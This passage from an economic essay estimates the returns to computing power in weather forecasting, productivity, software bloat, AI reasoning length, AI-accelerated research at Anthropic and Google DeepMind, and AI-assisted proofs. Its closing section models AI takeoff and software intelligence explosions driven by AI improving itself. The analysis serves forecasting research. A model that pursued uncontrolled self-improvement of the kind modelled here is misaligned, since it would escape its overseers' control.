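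The shares in the last column also need careful interpretation. Chess ratings and computing power both rose steadily for about sixty years, but anything else that rose steadily, such as the quality of algorithms, would fit the ratings nearly as well. In MIT News' *Q&A*, Thompson says that users had to keep redesigning their algorithms to use 10 or 100 times more computing power, and the study credits those redesigns to computing. Better algorithms alone could achieve a great deal. One experiment the study cites suggests that a modern chess program on a 1994 personal computer would have played at world champion Garry Kasparov's level, several years before IBM's Deep Blue did on a supercomputer.

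The evidence that computing power caused the improvement is strongest for weather. Before buying a bigger machine, forecasters test whether running a model for longer improves its predictions, and Thompson reports that accuracy jumps when the new machine arrives. The evidence is weakest for proteins and oil. Only five of about 200 papers on protein folding gave enough information to estimate computing power. The oil result covers one company and depends on separating the benefit of computing from a 14-point annual fall in success as the easy wells ran out. Because computing power also increased over time, a regression can't reliably separate the two effects.

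### What a third of a degree is worth

In 1972, three-day temperature forecasts from NOAA, the US weather agency, were off by an average of 5.8°F. By 2017 the error was 3.0°F. NOAA's computing power grew by about 51% a year, so each degree of improvement took a thousandfold increase in power and around 17 years.

Thompson's team cites an estimate that weather forecasts are worth $31.5 billion a year to the US economy. Computing power grew roughly 130-millionfold between 1972 and 2017. If the value of forecasts had grown in proportion, the 1972 forecasts would have been worth about $250 a year to the whole country. Their value clearly grew far less than that. Even if it had grown a hundredfold, the elasticity of forecast value with respect to computing power would be only about 0.25.

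Even when accuracy improves only linearly, its value can grow faster. Some decisions need a minimum level of accuracy, and a forecast just short of it is useless for them. Greater accuracy also makes longer-range forecasts usable. By the study's regressions, a seven-day forecast in 2017 was off by about 5°F, less than a three-day forecast was in 1972. Four more days of notice could let a farmer bring in a crop before a frost. But each extra day of notice at the same accuracy took roughly 15 to 50 times as much computing power.

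Each further reduction in error can also be worth less than the last. Suppose the damage from a bad forecast rises with the square of the error. Reducing the error from 6 degrees to 5 then removes 11 units of damage, while reducing it from 4 to 3 removes only 7. The overall value of forecasts isn't enough to determine which effect is stronger, because it doesn't isolate the value of the latest improvement of a third of a degree.

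Computing can be an excellent investment even when value rises only linearly. Suppose that NOAA's computing costs $1 million a year and that the third of a degree gained from each tenfold increase is worth $1 billion a year. The first increase costs an extra $9 million, the second $90 million and the third $900 million, so all three are worthwhile. The fourth costs an extra $9 billion, so it isn't worthwhile until computing gets about ten times cheaper, which takes just under seven years if prices halve every two years.

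Moore's law kept making the next step affordable in this way. Thompson and colleagues worry that progress in many fields will slow as chips improve more slowly. For now, AI developers depend less on cheaper chips, but only because they are raising their spending so quickly.

### Solow's productivity puzzle

For a long time, faster computers also seemed to do little for the wider economy. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". *Computers and Output Growth Revisited* (Oliner and Sichel, 1994) notes that US companies had spent billions of dollars on information technology, yet analysts couldn't show that it had contributed much to productivity.

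Oliner and Sichel concluded that people had expected too much, because computers were still a small part of the economy's capital. Economists estimate an input's contribution to growth by multiplying its share of national income by its growth rate. If computers earn 1% of income and the stock of computers grows by 25% a year, they add a quarter of a percentage point to annual growth. *The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s* (Oliner and Sichel, 2000) estimates that computer hardware contributed about that much a year from 1974 to 1995. Some economists instead blamed the time companies took to learn to use the new equipment, as in the J-curve, but Oliner and Sichel describe that explanation as controversial.

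Productivity growth recovered in the late 1990s. From the end of 1995 to the end of 1999, output per hour grew at about 2.75% a year, nearly double the average for the previous 25 years. Companies had more than quadrupled their annual investment in computers, after adjusting for price and quality. Jorgenson and Stiroh (2000) found that computer prices fell by nearly 28% a year from 1995 to 1998 and that hardware's contribution to growth increased more than fivefold, to 0.46 percentage points a year. Oliner and Sichel credit the use of information technology and the production of computers with about two-thirds of the speed-up in productivity growth between the first and second halves of the decade.

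Much of that recovery came from making computers rather than using them. According to *Accounting for Growth in the Information Age*, industries that produced information technology earned less than 5% of national income but accounted for nearly half of the surge in productivity growth after 1995. A factory that makes twice as many chips with the same staff raises measured productivity even if buyers do nothing useful with the chips.

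Multiplying income share by growth rate gives a rough figure for AI too. Anthropic and OpenAI's combined revenue equals about one three-hundredth of US GDP. If an input with that share of income grows 2.6-fold a year, as AI computing capacity recently has, it adds about 0.3 percentage points a year to growth, which would be easy to miss in quarterly data. The true figure could be quite different, because many of the companies' customers are abroad and the method assumes that prices reflect value.

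### Why software uses up faster hardware

In 1995 the computer scientist Niklaus Wirth complained that software was getting slower more rapidly than hardware was getting faster. Programmers now call this Wirth's law, although Wirth attributed the idea to Martin Reiser. An industry joke, "What Andy giveth, Bill taketh away," referred to Andy Grove, who ran the chipmaker Intel, and Bill Gates, who ran Microsoft.

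The joke had some basis. In 2008 the journalist Randall Kennedy reported that Microsoft Office 2007 on a typical 2007 computer ran a set of tasks at half the speed of Office 2000 on a computer from 2000. On Windows Vista, Office 2007 used over twelve times as much memory and almost three times as much processing power as Office 2000.

In *Keyboard latency*, Luu describes using a high-speed camera to check an impression that old computers felt quicker. According to PC Gamer's *The latency problem*, an Apple IIe from the early 1980s took 30 milliseconds to show a letter after a key was pressed, while a 2016 ThinkPad laptop took 150. The research lab Ink & Switch suggests people may start to notice such delays at about 70 milliseconds. Some of the delay comes from hardware, since a typical modern keyboard alone adds as much as the entire process took on a fast 1970s machine. The test doesn't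 measure what else a computer can do, and the laptop can do far more.

Wirth blamed software bloat on fast hardware, which made waste tolerable, and on customers who couldn't tell essential features from attractive ones. Another cause is that programmers build on existing code. MIT CSAIL's *if transistors can’t get smaller, then software developers have to get smarter* gives the example of a program that needs to recognise only a spoken yes or no. Adapting a general speech recogniser is quicker than writing a new program, but it makes the computer do unnecessary work. If a program has twenty layers of reused code, each 80% as efficient as a custom solution, it does about 87 times as much work as it needs to.

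In *There's plenty of room at the Top*, Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues (2020) argue that reducing this kind of inefficiency could keep computers getting faster after chips stop shrinking. Their best-known example is a short program that multiplies two large tables of numbers. Mytton's *Paper notes* reports that rewriting it from Python, which is easy to use, into the lower-level language C made it 47 times as fast, and full optimisation made it 62,806 times as fast as the original. Schardl (2023) shows the intermediate steps in a version for an MIT course.

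| Version | Running time | Speed relative to Python |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 5 hours 51 minutes | 1 |
| Java | 40 minutes | 9 |
| C | 19 minutes | 18 |
| C with reordered loops and compiler optimisation | 55 seconds | 385 |
| The same, with loops running in parallel | 3 seconds | 6,921 |
| Fully tuned to the processor | 0.39 seconds | 53,292 |

The slow version can be the right choice. Suppose the computer costs $1 an hour, and tuning the program takes an engineer ten hours at $100 an hour. Tuning saves less than $6 per run, so it pays for itself only after about 170 runs. A scientist who needs the answer once should run the Python version overnight, but a company that runs the program a million times a day should pay the engineer. Leiserson (2018), in *Introduction & Matrix Multiplication*, calls performance the currency of computing, because programmers can trade it for other things they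 want, such as code that's easier to read, test and maintain.

Bloat is therefore sometimes waste and sometimes a sensible use of cheap computing to save programmers' labour. Either way, the speed at which users get their results improves less than the chip's speed does. But a faster chip can also be more valuable than its speed alone would suggest, when the labour saved lets someone write a program that would otherwise not exist.

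### How much of AI's computing is bloat

In AI, bloat would be computation that doesn't improve the result. Researchers have measured it best in reasoning text. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) tested five reasoning models on five benchmarks, checking at every step whether the answer the model would have given matched its final one. Between 41% and 52% of reasoning tokens came after the model had first reached its final answer.

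Cutting all of those tokens would be unwise, because there is no way to tell in advance whether the model's first answer will survive checking. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) notes that researchers have no settled definition of redundant reasoning, though users routinely wait tens of seconds for an answer to begin.

Some of the extra reasoning is harmful. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) found that models working on questions with images sometimes reached a correct answer, kept reasoning and finished with a wrong one. When they kept the correct answer, they added an average of about 5 to 18 needless statements, depending on the model. The model that added the fewest had learned in training to choose between fast and slow reasoning for each question, which suggests that developers can remove some of the needless reasoning.

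Finished answers can be bloated too. In *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026) gave 76 models 304 prompts that needed only a very short reply, such as the name of a capital city or a single line of code. They counted the characters beyond the shortest adequate answer, and the typical excess differed about tenfold between models. Earlier research they cite found that training on people's preferences can reward longer answers even when they are no better. Wirth similarly complained that software customers had trouble telling essential features from inessential ones.

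It is harder to say how much AI-written code is unnecessary. METR's first trial found only inconclusive signs that programmers write longer code with AI, and any extra lines may be useful tests. The fast-growing volume of code at AI laboratories is therefore poor evidence of either waste or progress.

The largest potential waste is using a top model for work a small one could do. *The Epoch Brief* estimates that the chips shipped through 2027 could run roughly 12 to 67 times as many cheap agents as advanced ones, so someone who asks the most advanced model to sort routine emails may use dozens of times as much computing as necessary. No one seems to have measured how often this happens. Using the top model can still be sensible, because choosing the right model for each email takes effort and a mistake may cost more than the computing.

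Waste lowers the elasticity of usefulness with respect to compute only if the wasted share grows. Suppose usefulness follows a power law, with exponent b, in the part of total compute C that does useful work. If that part is always half, usefulness is lower at every level of C but the elasticity is still b. If the useful share shrinks as C^−d, the elasticity falls to b(1 − d). Wirth's law, taken literally, requires d to be greater than one, so that more computing power gives people slower results. AI seems far from that. Even if models wasted none of their reasoning two years ago and waste half of it now, while the capacity to run them grew 4.6-fold a year, d would be only about 0.23, which would reduce the elasticity by about a quarter.

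### Where the comparison with software bloat fails

AI has needed less computing over the years to do the same task, unlike Office, which needed more. Epoch AI compares two models that each solved about 27% of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. In April 2025, o4-mini used about 43 million tokens, and in December, GPT-5.2 used about 5 million. Tokens from different models can take different amounts of computing, but Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* also reports that leading performance becomes available on consumer hardware within a year.

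People who always use the newest model see something closer to Wirth's law. The price of running frontier models on benchmarks has been rising 3- to 18-fold a year, because the models are larger and reason for longer. That could be bloat, but Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* offers another explanation. Longer tasks take more tokens, just as they take people more hours, so spending can rise because models are doing more work, with the cost staying at a constant fraction of what people would charge. Extra tokens yield less and less beyond some task length, which increases as models improve.

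Telling the two explanations apart requires holding the task fixed. A tenfold rise in an agent's bill is bloat if the agent is still completing the same one-hour project with no better result, but its users have lost nothing if it now completes ten-hour projects instead.

The incentives differ as well. Microsoft didn't pay for the faster computers that its customers needed to run Office. An AI company that sells a monthly subscription pays for every needless token itself, so it has good reason to cut them. But when it charges by the token, its customers pay for the waste, and the pressure to reduce it has to come from competition.

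Waste also matters less when computing replaces expensive labour. Suppose an agent uses $10 of tokens, half of them needlessly, on a job that would take a person three hours at $50 an hour. Removing the waste would save $5, while using the agent saves $140, minus the cost of checking its work. Bloat can become expensive when it slows that checking. If the agent's report is twice as long as necessary and takes an extra hour to read, that hour costs $50, ten times as much as the wasted tokens.

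Perhaps the most important difference is what developers can do with extra computing power. Slater (1998), writing in *Microprocessor Report*, thought that personal computers were probably already fast enough to run a truly useful writing assistant, but that nobody knew how to write the software. Faster chips couldn't supply an understanding of language, so much of their speed went to other things. Language models acquire that understanding through training, and more training compute generally improves it. An AI developer with ten times the compute can therefore build a better product, even if the improvement is much less than tenfold.

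## How much AI speeds up AI research and other science

More compute could also make AI more useful indirectly. If AI helps researchers find better training methods, every later unit of compute produces a better model. AI companies have published striking figures about this, but the figures measure different things. Some count output, such as lines of code or hours of work by AI agents, while others estimate how much faster the research staff work. The rate at which models improve matters most for future AI, and it can change much less than output or staff speed.

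Even the claim that AI makes staff faster can mean several things. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asks how much faster employees would have to do everything, including meetings and thinking, for the company to do equally well without AI. If the answer is four times, having AI is worth as much to the company as each employee doing four hours of work every hour. Hiring four times as many people would help much less, because they would have to coordinate. The share of work that AI does is a poor measure of either the speedup or the number of extra staff it is equivalent to. If AI writes 90% of the code, staff aren't necessarily ten times as fast, since the remaining 10% could take most of their time.

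### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic, ending in late October, with a team equivalent to 2.5 full-time employees. The team interviewed about 15 Anthropic staff and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free tokens for the work.

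METR's main measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but says it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

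When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration was only 1.4-fold. Bot Mutiny reports that METR considered two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which would make comparing them less informative. A simpler possibility is that other developers have sped up less.

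The scores might also show a single jump rather than a lasting acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, explains that the public models alone could fit a one-time jump when Anthropic introduced its Claude Mythos models, with the same pace of improvement before and after. The unreleased models in METR's data make that explanation hard to defend. A combination of the two is still possible, because dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep also fits the data quite well.

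METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for most of it, perhaps 80%, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the pace of progress also nearly doubled around April 2024. That earlier speedup happened without much help from AI, so a faster pace is weak evidence by itself that AI is doing the research.

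Outsiders can't check the 80% figure, because Anthropic removed METR's reasons for it from the public report. METR says the company redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR was free to state its main conclusions, but readers have to rely on its judgement of the evidence.

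Anthropic's own August estimate was similar. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the company publicly said AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In a private version of its report, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in that version.

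On dprkay's reading of the graph, Anthropic's scores now rise by about 29 points a year, so if the pace has nearly doubled, it was about 15 before. If AI caused 80% of the difference, it adds about 11 points a year. In the older model families discussed earlier, a tenfold increase in training compute added 8 to 15 points. By this very rough comparison, AI's help would give Anthropic as much extra progress each year as multiplying its training compute by 5 to 24.

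### From 45 times the code to twice the pace

Anthropic's code output has grown far more than its pace of progress. According to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026), the company reported in a securities filing that daily code per engineer in the third quarter was over 45 times the 2024 level. Comparing that with METR's figure of 1.9 for the pace of progress gives an elasticity of about 0.17.

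A calculation by Thomas Kwa of METR helps explain the gap. Kwa (2026) started from an earlier Anthropic figure, an eightfold rise in code per contributor by the second quarter of 2026, and asked how much more research each person could do with it. Let M be the growth in code and β the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. If everything else they do stays the same, a standard economic model called Cobb-Douglas gives

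staff speed = M^β

When researchers spend half their time coding, β is 0.5, and eight times as much code makes them 2.8 times as productive. Each additional program adds less because it is of little use without an idea to test and someone to interpret the results.

Redwood Research provides the remaining steps from staff to models. Researchers need compute to test their ideas, so Redwood estimates that software progress grows as

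(staff speed)^0.55 × (compute for experiments)^0.45

It also assumes that about two-thirds of AI progress comes from software and the rest from larger training runs. If staff become four times as fast and nothing else changes, software progress becomes about 2.1 times as fast. Overall progress becomes about 1.8 times as fast, because the part that comes from larger training runs doesn't speed up.

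The exponent for staff speed is uncertain, and Redwood considers 0.3 and 0.7 plausible alternatives. The table shows how much the choice matters.

| Staff speed | Overall pace, exponent 0.3 | Overall pace, exponent 0.55 | Overall pace, exponent 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| 4 times | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| 10 times | 1.7 | 2.7 | 3.7 |
| Staff speed needed to double the pace | 21 times | 5.3 times | 3.7 times |

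For a 45-fold increase in code, the same calculation makes staff 6.7 times as fast, software progress 2.8 times as fast and overall progress 2.2 times as fast. That is close to METR's estimate, but the agreement is partly luck. Kwa's result for eightfold growth barely depends on how easily code can substitute for other research work, because of a mathematical coincidence that disappears at 45-fold growth. With 45 times the code, plausible values for substitution (σ between 0.5 and 2) make staff 3.7 to 12 times as fast and overall progress 1.7 to 3 times as fast.

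Some of the new lines of code are also worth less than the old ones. In METR's first trial with programmers, people may have written about 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI, though Kwa calls that central estimate sketchy. Dividing Anthropic's 45 by 1.8 lowers the predicted gain in overall progress from 2.2 to 1.9. Kwa also describes colleagues at METR generating code they would not have written by hand, such as a tool to draw the dependencies between a project's tasks. Such code can be worth having when it takes five minutes, but a thousand lines of it may advance research less than ten lines that fix a training run.

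(The jump from 8-fold to 45-fold within a quarter is so large that Anthropic may have counted differently. Kwa's figure includes everyone who had contributed code in the past year, while the later one is per engineer.)

Direct estimates of staff speed vary even more. In spring 2026, Redwood guessed that AI made Anthropic's employees about 1.55 times as fast, while the median answer in a company survey was four times. *My picture of the present in AI* estimated that a 1.6-fold gain in engineering speed increased the pace of AI progress by only about 15%. More recently, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) mentions informal reports from Anthropic staff of a 12-fold gain. METR's trials showed that skilled people have badly misjudged AI's effect on their own speed, so none of these numbers should carry much weight.

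By Redwood's formula, a 12-fold gain in staff speed would roughly triple the pace of progress, well above METR's estimate. But Cotra argues that a very large gain in staff speed could be compatible with a doubling of the pace. Faster research uses up the easier discoveries sooner, so each further improvement takes more work. At the start, staff working four to nine times as fast would have been enough to double the pace. After months of faster progress, they may have to work perhaps ten times as fast to maintain that doubled pace.

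### What coding speed can't fix

Suppose an experiment takes one day to design, five days to program, one day to review and three days to run. If AI makes the programming ten times as fast, the cycle falls from 10 days to 5.5, which makes it 1.8 times as fast. If the programming becomes 45 times as fast, the cycle takes 5.1 days and is 1.96 times as fast. Even instant programming would only double the speed, because design, review and running would still take five days, an example of Amdahl's law.

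In this example, each experiment needs one program, so researchers who work through one experiment at a time could use at most twice as much code. Kwa makes the same point with the general formula. If code and other work had to stay in fixed proportion, and coding took half the time, code output could at most double. Anthropic's increase is far larger, so its researchers must also be doing things they didn't do before. They could be testing many more ideas, or producing a lot of code that matters little.

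Researchers can do other work while an experiment runs. With instant programming, each experiment in the example would take two days of a researcher's time instead of seven, so one person could start 3.5 times as many. Those experiments would also need 3.5 times as many chips, so compute can quickly become the limit once AI removes the shortage of programmers.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses this to challenge METR's 80% figure. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, which is separate from the compute researchers use to test ideas. If AI makes staff four times as productive, Anthropic has good reason to give them about four times as much compute for experiments. By Redwood's exponents, staff would then account for 55% of the gain in software progress and compute for 45%. Taking 55% of METR's 80% gives AI a direct share of 44%.

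That calculation assumes that Anthropic could get the extra chips, or was willing to take them from customers and training runs. The right share also depends on the question. If Anthropic bought more compute for experiments only because AI gave researchers more to test, it would have had neither gain without AI, and METR's 80% could still be a fair answer. Tadepalli's lower share is more relevant to the question of what AI would achieve with a fixed supply of chips.

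Choosing which experiments to run is harder to speed up than programming. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* separates the two by dividing model building into research and engineering. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal Anthropic test of Claude at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude's choice of the next step matched the human researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. The improvement is substantial, but research consists of many such choices, and a bad one can waste weeks of computing.

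Anthropic also tries to measure the share of its research that AI leads. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), that share rose from below 1% in February to 26% in August. Campbell's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (2026) also reports the 26% figure. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from internal records and had Claude investigate how staff did them. A separate Claude model graded the level of automation. Claude collaborated on or led more than 90% of the work but did none of it entirely by itself.

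Some tasks matter far more than others, so these figures don't mean that 26% of the progress came from Claude. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that AI-driven work used only about 12% of Anthropic's research compute in one week of July. AI may have led mostly smaller experiments, though the two figures cover different periods and may define AI-led work differently. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training.

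Even so, Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop Anthropic's progress from accelerating further over the next year. This forecast is about one unusually well-funded company, and it could be right even if compute is a serious limit, provided Anthropic can keep buying more.

### A different report from Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's experience suggests that AI can write most of a lab's code without noticeably speeding up the lab's progress. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), the company reported in October that its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, but the company credited this to more compute and investment.

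Within weeks, however, Google DeepMind's head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, in an interview reported in The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). AI may have become more useful between the two statements, or Kavukcuoglu may have meant how often the company releases models rather than how much each one improves. An interview is also weaker evidence than a measured index, especially when an executive is promoting a product.

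Differences between laboratories could explain part of the contrast with Anthropic. *My picture of the present in AI* guessed earlier in the year that Google DeepMind gained much less from AI, because its models were worse at programming and the organisation used them less. If AI has to reach a certain standard before researchers can hand work to it, a moderate lead in coding ability could produce a much larger lead in research speed. This explanation is still a guess, because the comparison covers only two companies, the indexes differ and most of the data is private.

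### Mathematics, where checking is cheap

In mathematics, heavy use of compute has already produced highly valuable research results. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reports that on 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Claude helped find. The hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, had been open since 1859. Alpöge guided the approach at first, but Claude did more of the work toward the end.

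OpenAI had solved another famous problem in September. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents worked for 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. They proved that a smooth outside force can make the equations produce infinite speeds. Two months later, Tristan Buckmaster and Alpöge proved that this can happen without an outside force, as Terence Tao describes in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity* (2026).

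OpenAI's agents worked for a total of 880,000 hours in four days, or about 100 years of continuous work, which people could not have coordinated in that time. But the agents may have started with a human idea about where to look. Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about unpublished work with Alpöge, while OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, some of the result's value came from that idea, and the same compute might have found nothing without it.

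Computers can check such proofs reliably. The Riemann proof is written in Lean, a language in which a program verifies every logical step. At 17 million lines, the proof is far too long for a person to read, but the *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the day after its release. People still had to confirm that the theorem stated in the code was the Riemann hypothesis, but that takes far less work than following the proof.

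This changes how the returns to compute behave. Suppose each attempt at a proof has a one in 100,000 chance of success and attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.00001)^n

A thousand attempts have a 1% chance of producing a proof, 10,000 have 9.5%, and 100,000 have 63%. While success remains unlikely, ten times the compute gives nearly ten times the chance, so returns are close to proportionate (an elasticity near 1). By contrast, experiments with office workers found elasticities below 0.1.

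Without automatic checking, the same strategy would be impractical. If a mathematician needed one day to assess each attempt, assessing 10,000 attempts would take 40 working years. When a computer does the checking, giving a problem to AI can be worthwhile even if its chance of success is tiny.

More attempts don't always help. METR tested GPT-5 repeatedly and found many tasks on which it failed every time, and more failed attempts would be useless. A problem may need an idea that the model can't produce, in which case only a better model or a suggestion from a person would help. We also can't calculate an elasticity from a few famous successes, because the laboratories haven't published how much compute they spent on problems they failed to solve.

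The value of a proof is also hard to compare with other kinds of usefulness. Mathematicians had already derived many results on the assumption that the Riemann hypothesis was true, and the proof makes those results certain. That certainty matters a great deal in mathematics but may not make anyone money for years. Mathematicians also want to understand why a theorem is true, which is hard to learn from the proof's 17 million lines of code. A shorter version appeared within days but still had 76,000 lines, according to Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

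### Sciences that need physical experiments

AI can propose new drugs faster than a laboratory can test them. Suppose AI proposes 10,000 compounds, each with a one in 1,000 chance of working, but the laboratory can test only 50 a year. If the laboratory picks them at random, it has about a 5% chance each year of finding one that works. Proposing a million compounds would not change that. In mathematics, a computer could check all 10,000 ideas, and the chance of at least one success would be almost 100%.

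More compute can still help if it makes models better at choosing what to test. If a better model can pick 50 compounds that each have a one in 100 chance, the laboratory's chance of success rises from 5% to 39%. This gain depends on how fast the model's judgement improves with compute rather than on how many ideas it can generate. Each test still takes as long as the cells take to grow or the patients take to recover. Faster analysis and writing would shorten the rest of the project, but by Amdahl's law, waiting for tests would soon take up most of the project's time.

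AI research lies between these two cases. A program can check within seconds whether new code runs faster, and a small experiment may show within hours whether a training method looks promising. But methods that work on small models sometimes fail on large ones, and testing them at that scale can occupy thousands of chips for weeks.

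## What each answer implies for the speed of AI takeoff

When AI speeds up AI research, some of the gains from compute go into building better AI, which can speed up research again. Takeoff speed, or how quickly AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it or to transforming the economy, depends largely on the strength of this loop. If each round of improvement makes the next one come sooner, several years of progress could happen in one. But progress slows down again if ideas get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them.

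### The feedback loop and the returns parameter

Tom Davidson's 2023 compute-centred model of takeoff measures progress in effective compute. Better software raises effective compute, which allows more software research and so still better software. *the ai explosion might never happen* summarises the result. Davidson defined takeoff as the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them. The model's median estimate was 2.9 years, with an 80% interval from 0.8 to 12.5 years.

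Later work at Forethought focuses on a narrower possibility, a software intelligence explosion, in which AI progress keeps accelerating on a fixed stock of chips. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) starts from AI that can do all of the research itself. Eth and Davidson expect a company with such a system to run far more automated researchers than there are leading human ones, so progress would be fast at first. Whether it then speeds up or slows down depends on the returns parameter, r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

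Suppose a company has put 10,000 researcher-years into its software and now runs 10,000 AI researchers. They would double that total in one year.

- With r = 1, software efficiency doubles, so the same chips run 20,000 researchers. The next doubling of effort takes 20,000 researcher-years, which is again one year.
- With r = 2, efficiency quadruples, and 40,000 researchers finish the next doubling in six months. The one after that takes three months.
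- With r = 0.5, efficiency rises only 1.4-fold, and the next doubling takes 1.4 years.

Progress therefore accelerates if r is above one and slows if it is below. (The example changes the number of researchers only once per doubling, and it ignores researchers who duplicate each other's work.)

### A small model of the loop

A simple formula shows what drives the result. Let E be effective compute, starting at 1, and let its growth rate be

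growth rate = g × S(E) × E^−b

Here g is the growth rate at the start, S(E) is research speed, and b measures how much harder each further improvement becomes. Suppose first that research speed follows a power law, S = E^k. The growth rate is g × E^(k−b), so growth accelerates if k > b and slows if k < b. If AI does all the research and the number of AI researchers rises in proportion to E, the returns parameter r is k/b.

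If research speed is instead logarithmic, S = 1 + m ln E, growth may rise at first but must eventually slow, because a power of E always overtakes a logarithm.

If b = 0.3 and k = m = 0.5, each improvement is four times as hard by the time effective compute has grown a hundredfold. Under the power law, research is then ten times as fast, so growth rises to 2.5g. Under the logarithm, research is only 3.3 times as fast, so growth falls to 0.83g. The table adds a weaker power law and shows how long a millionfold gain would take if effective compute initially grew tenfold a year.

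| Research speed | Growth at E = 10 | At E = 100 | At E = 1,000 | At E = 1,000,000 | Years to a millionfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E^0.5 | 1.6g | 2.5g | 4.0g | 16g | 2.0 |
| E^0.2 | 0.79g | 0.63g | 0.50g | 0.25g | 12.9 |
| 1 + 0.5 ln E | 1.08g | 0.83g | 0.56g | 0.13g | 15.5 |

At a constant growth rate, the same gain would take six years. In the logarithmic case, growth briefly exceeds that rate, peaking at 1.12g when effective compute has grown about fourfold.

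In the first row, effective compute becomes infinite after about 2.2 years, which can't happen. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) points to the generation time, the time needed to go once around the loop, as a neglected limit. Effective compute can become infinite in a finite time only if the generation time shrinks toward zero. If training a new model always took three months, there could be at most four generations a year. Even then, if every generation brought a tenfold gain, effective compute would grow 10,000-fold a year.

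The same paper finds a class of growth that is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite. The logarithmic case in the table would belong to this class if b were zero, so logarithmic research speed prevents acceleration only when ideas also get harder to find.

### Why logarithmic test scores don't rule out a fast takeoff

The same trend in test scores could accompany either the explosive or the logarithmic case in the table. Suppose each tenfold increase in effective compute (E) adds 10 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. If every 10 points made research 3.2 times as fast, research speed would follow E^0.5, the explosive case. If every 10 points instead added 1.15 times the starting speed, research speed would follow the logarithmic case.

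Logarithmic benchmark gains alone neither rule out a fast takeoff nor support one. Takeoff speed depends on how much research speeds up as effective compute grows.

Ord's argument that each gain takes a multiple of the compute applies most directly to progress that companies buy with larger budgets, whereas a software explosion would raise effective compute without new chips. Shallow scaling could still slow such an explosion, because the less a model gains from each tenfold increase in effective compute, the less it is likely to speed up research. But if AI researchers found one of the far more efficient ways of learning that Ord suspects exist, capabilities could jump even if k were too low for lasting acceleration.

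METR's finding that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before gives a very rough idea of the real exponent. Epoch AI's best guess is that the industry's effective compute grows about fiftyfold a year. If the pace of progress nearly doubled over such a year and nothing else changed, k − b would be about 0.16, which is enough for progress to accelerate. But Anthropic was also adding staff and chips, which would have raised its pace without any help from AI. If staff and chips were held fixed, as in a software explosion, k − b could easily be negative.

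### Estimates of the returns parameter

Researchers estimate r by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort, which they usually measure by headcount. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) collects results from several teams, including Davidson and Houlden, Ho and Whitfill, and Erdil and colleagues, and adds a new result.

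| Source | Evidence | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
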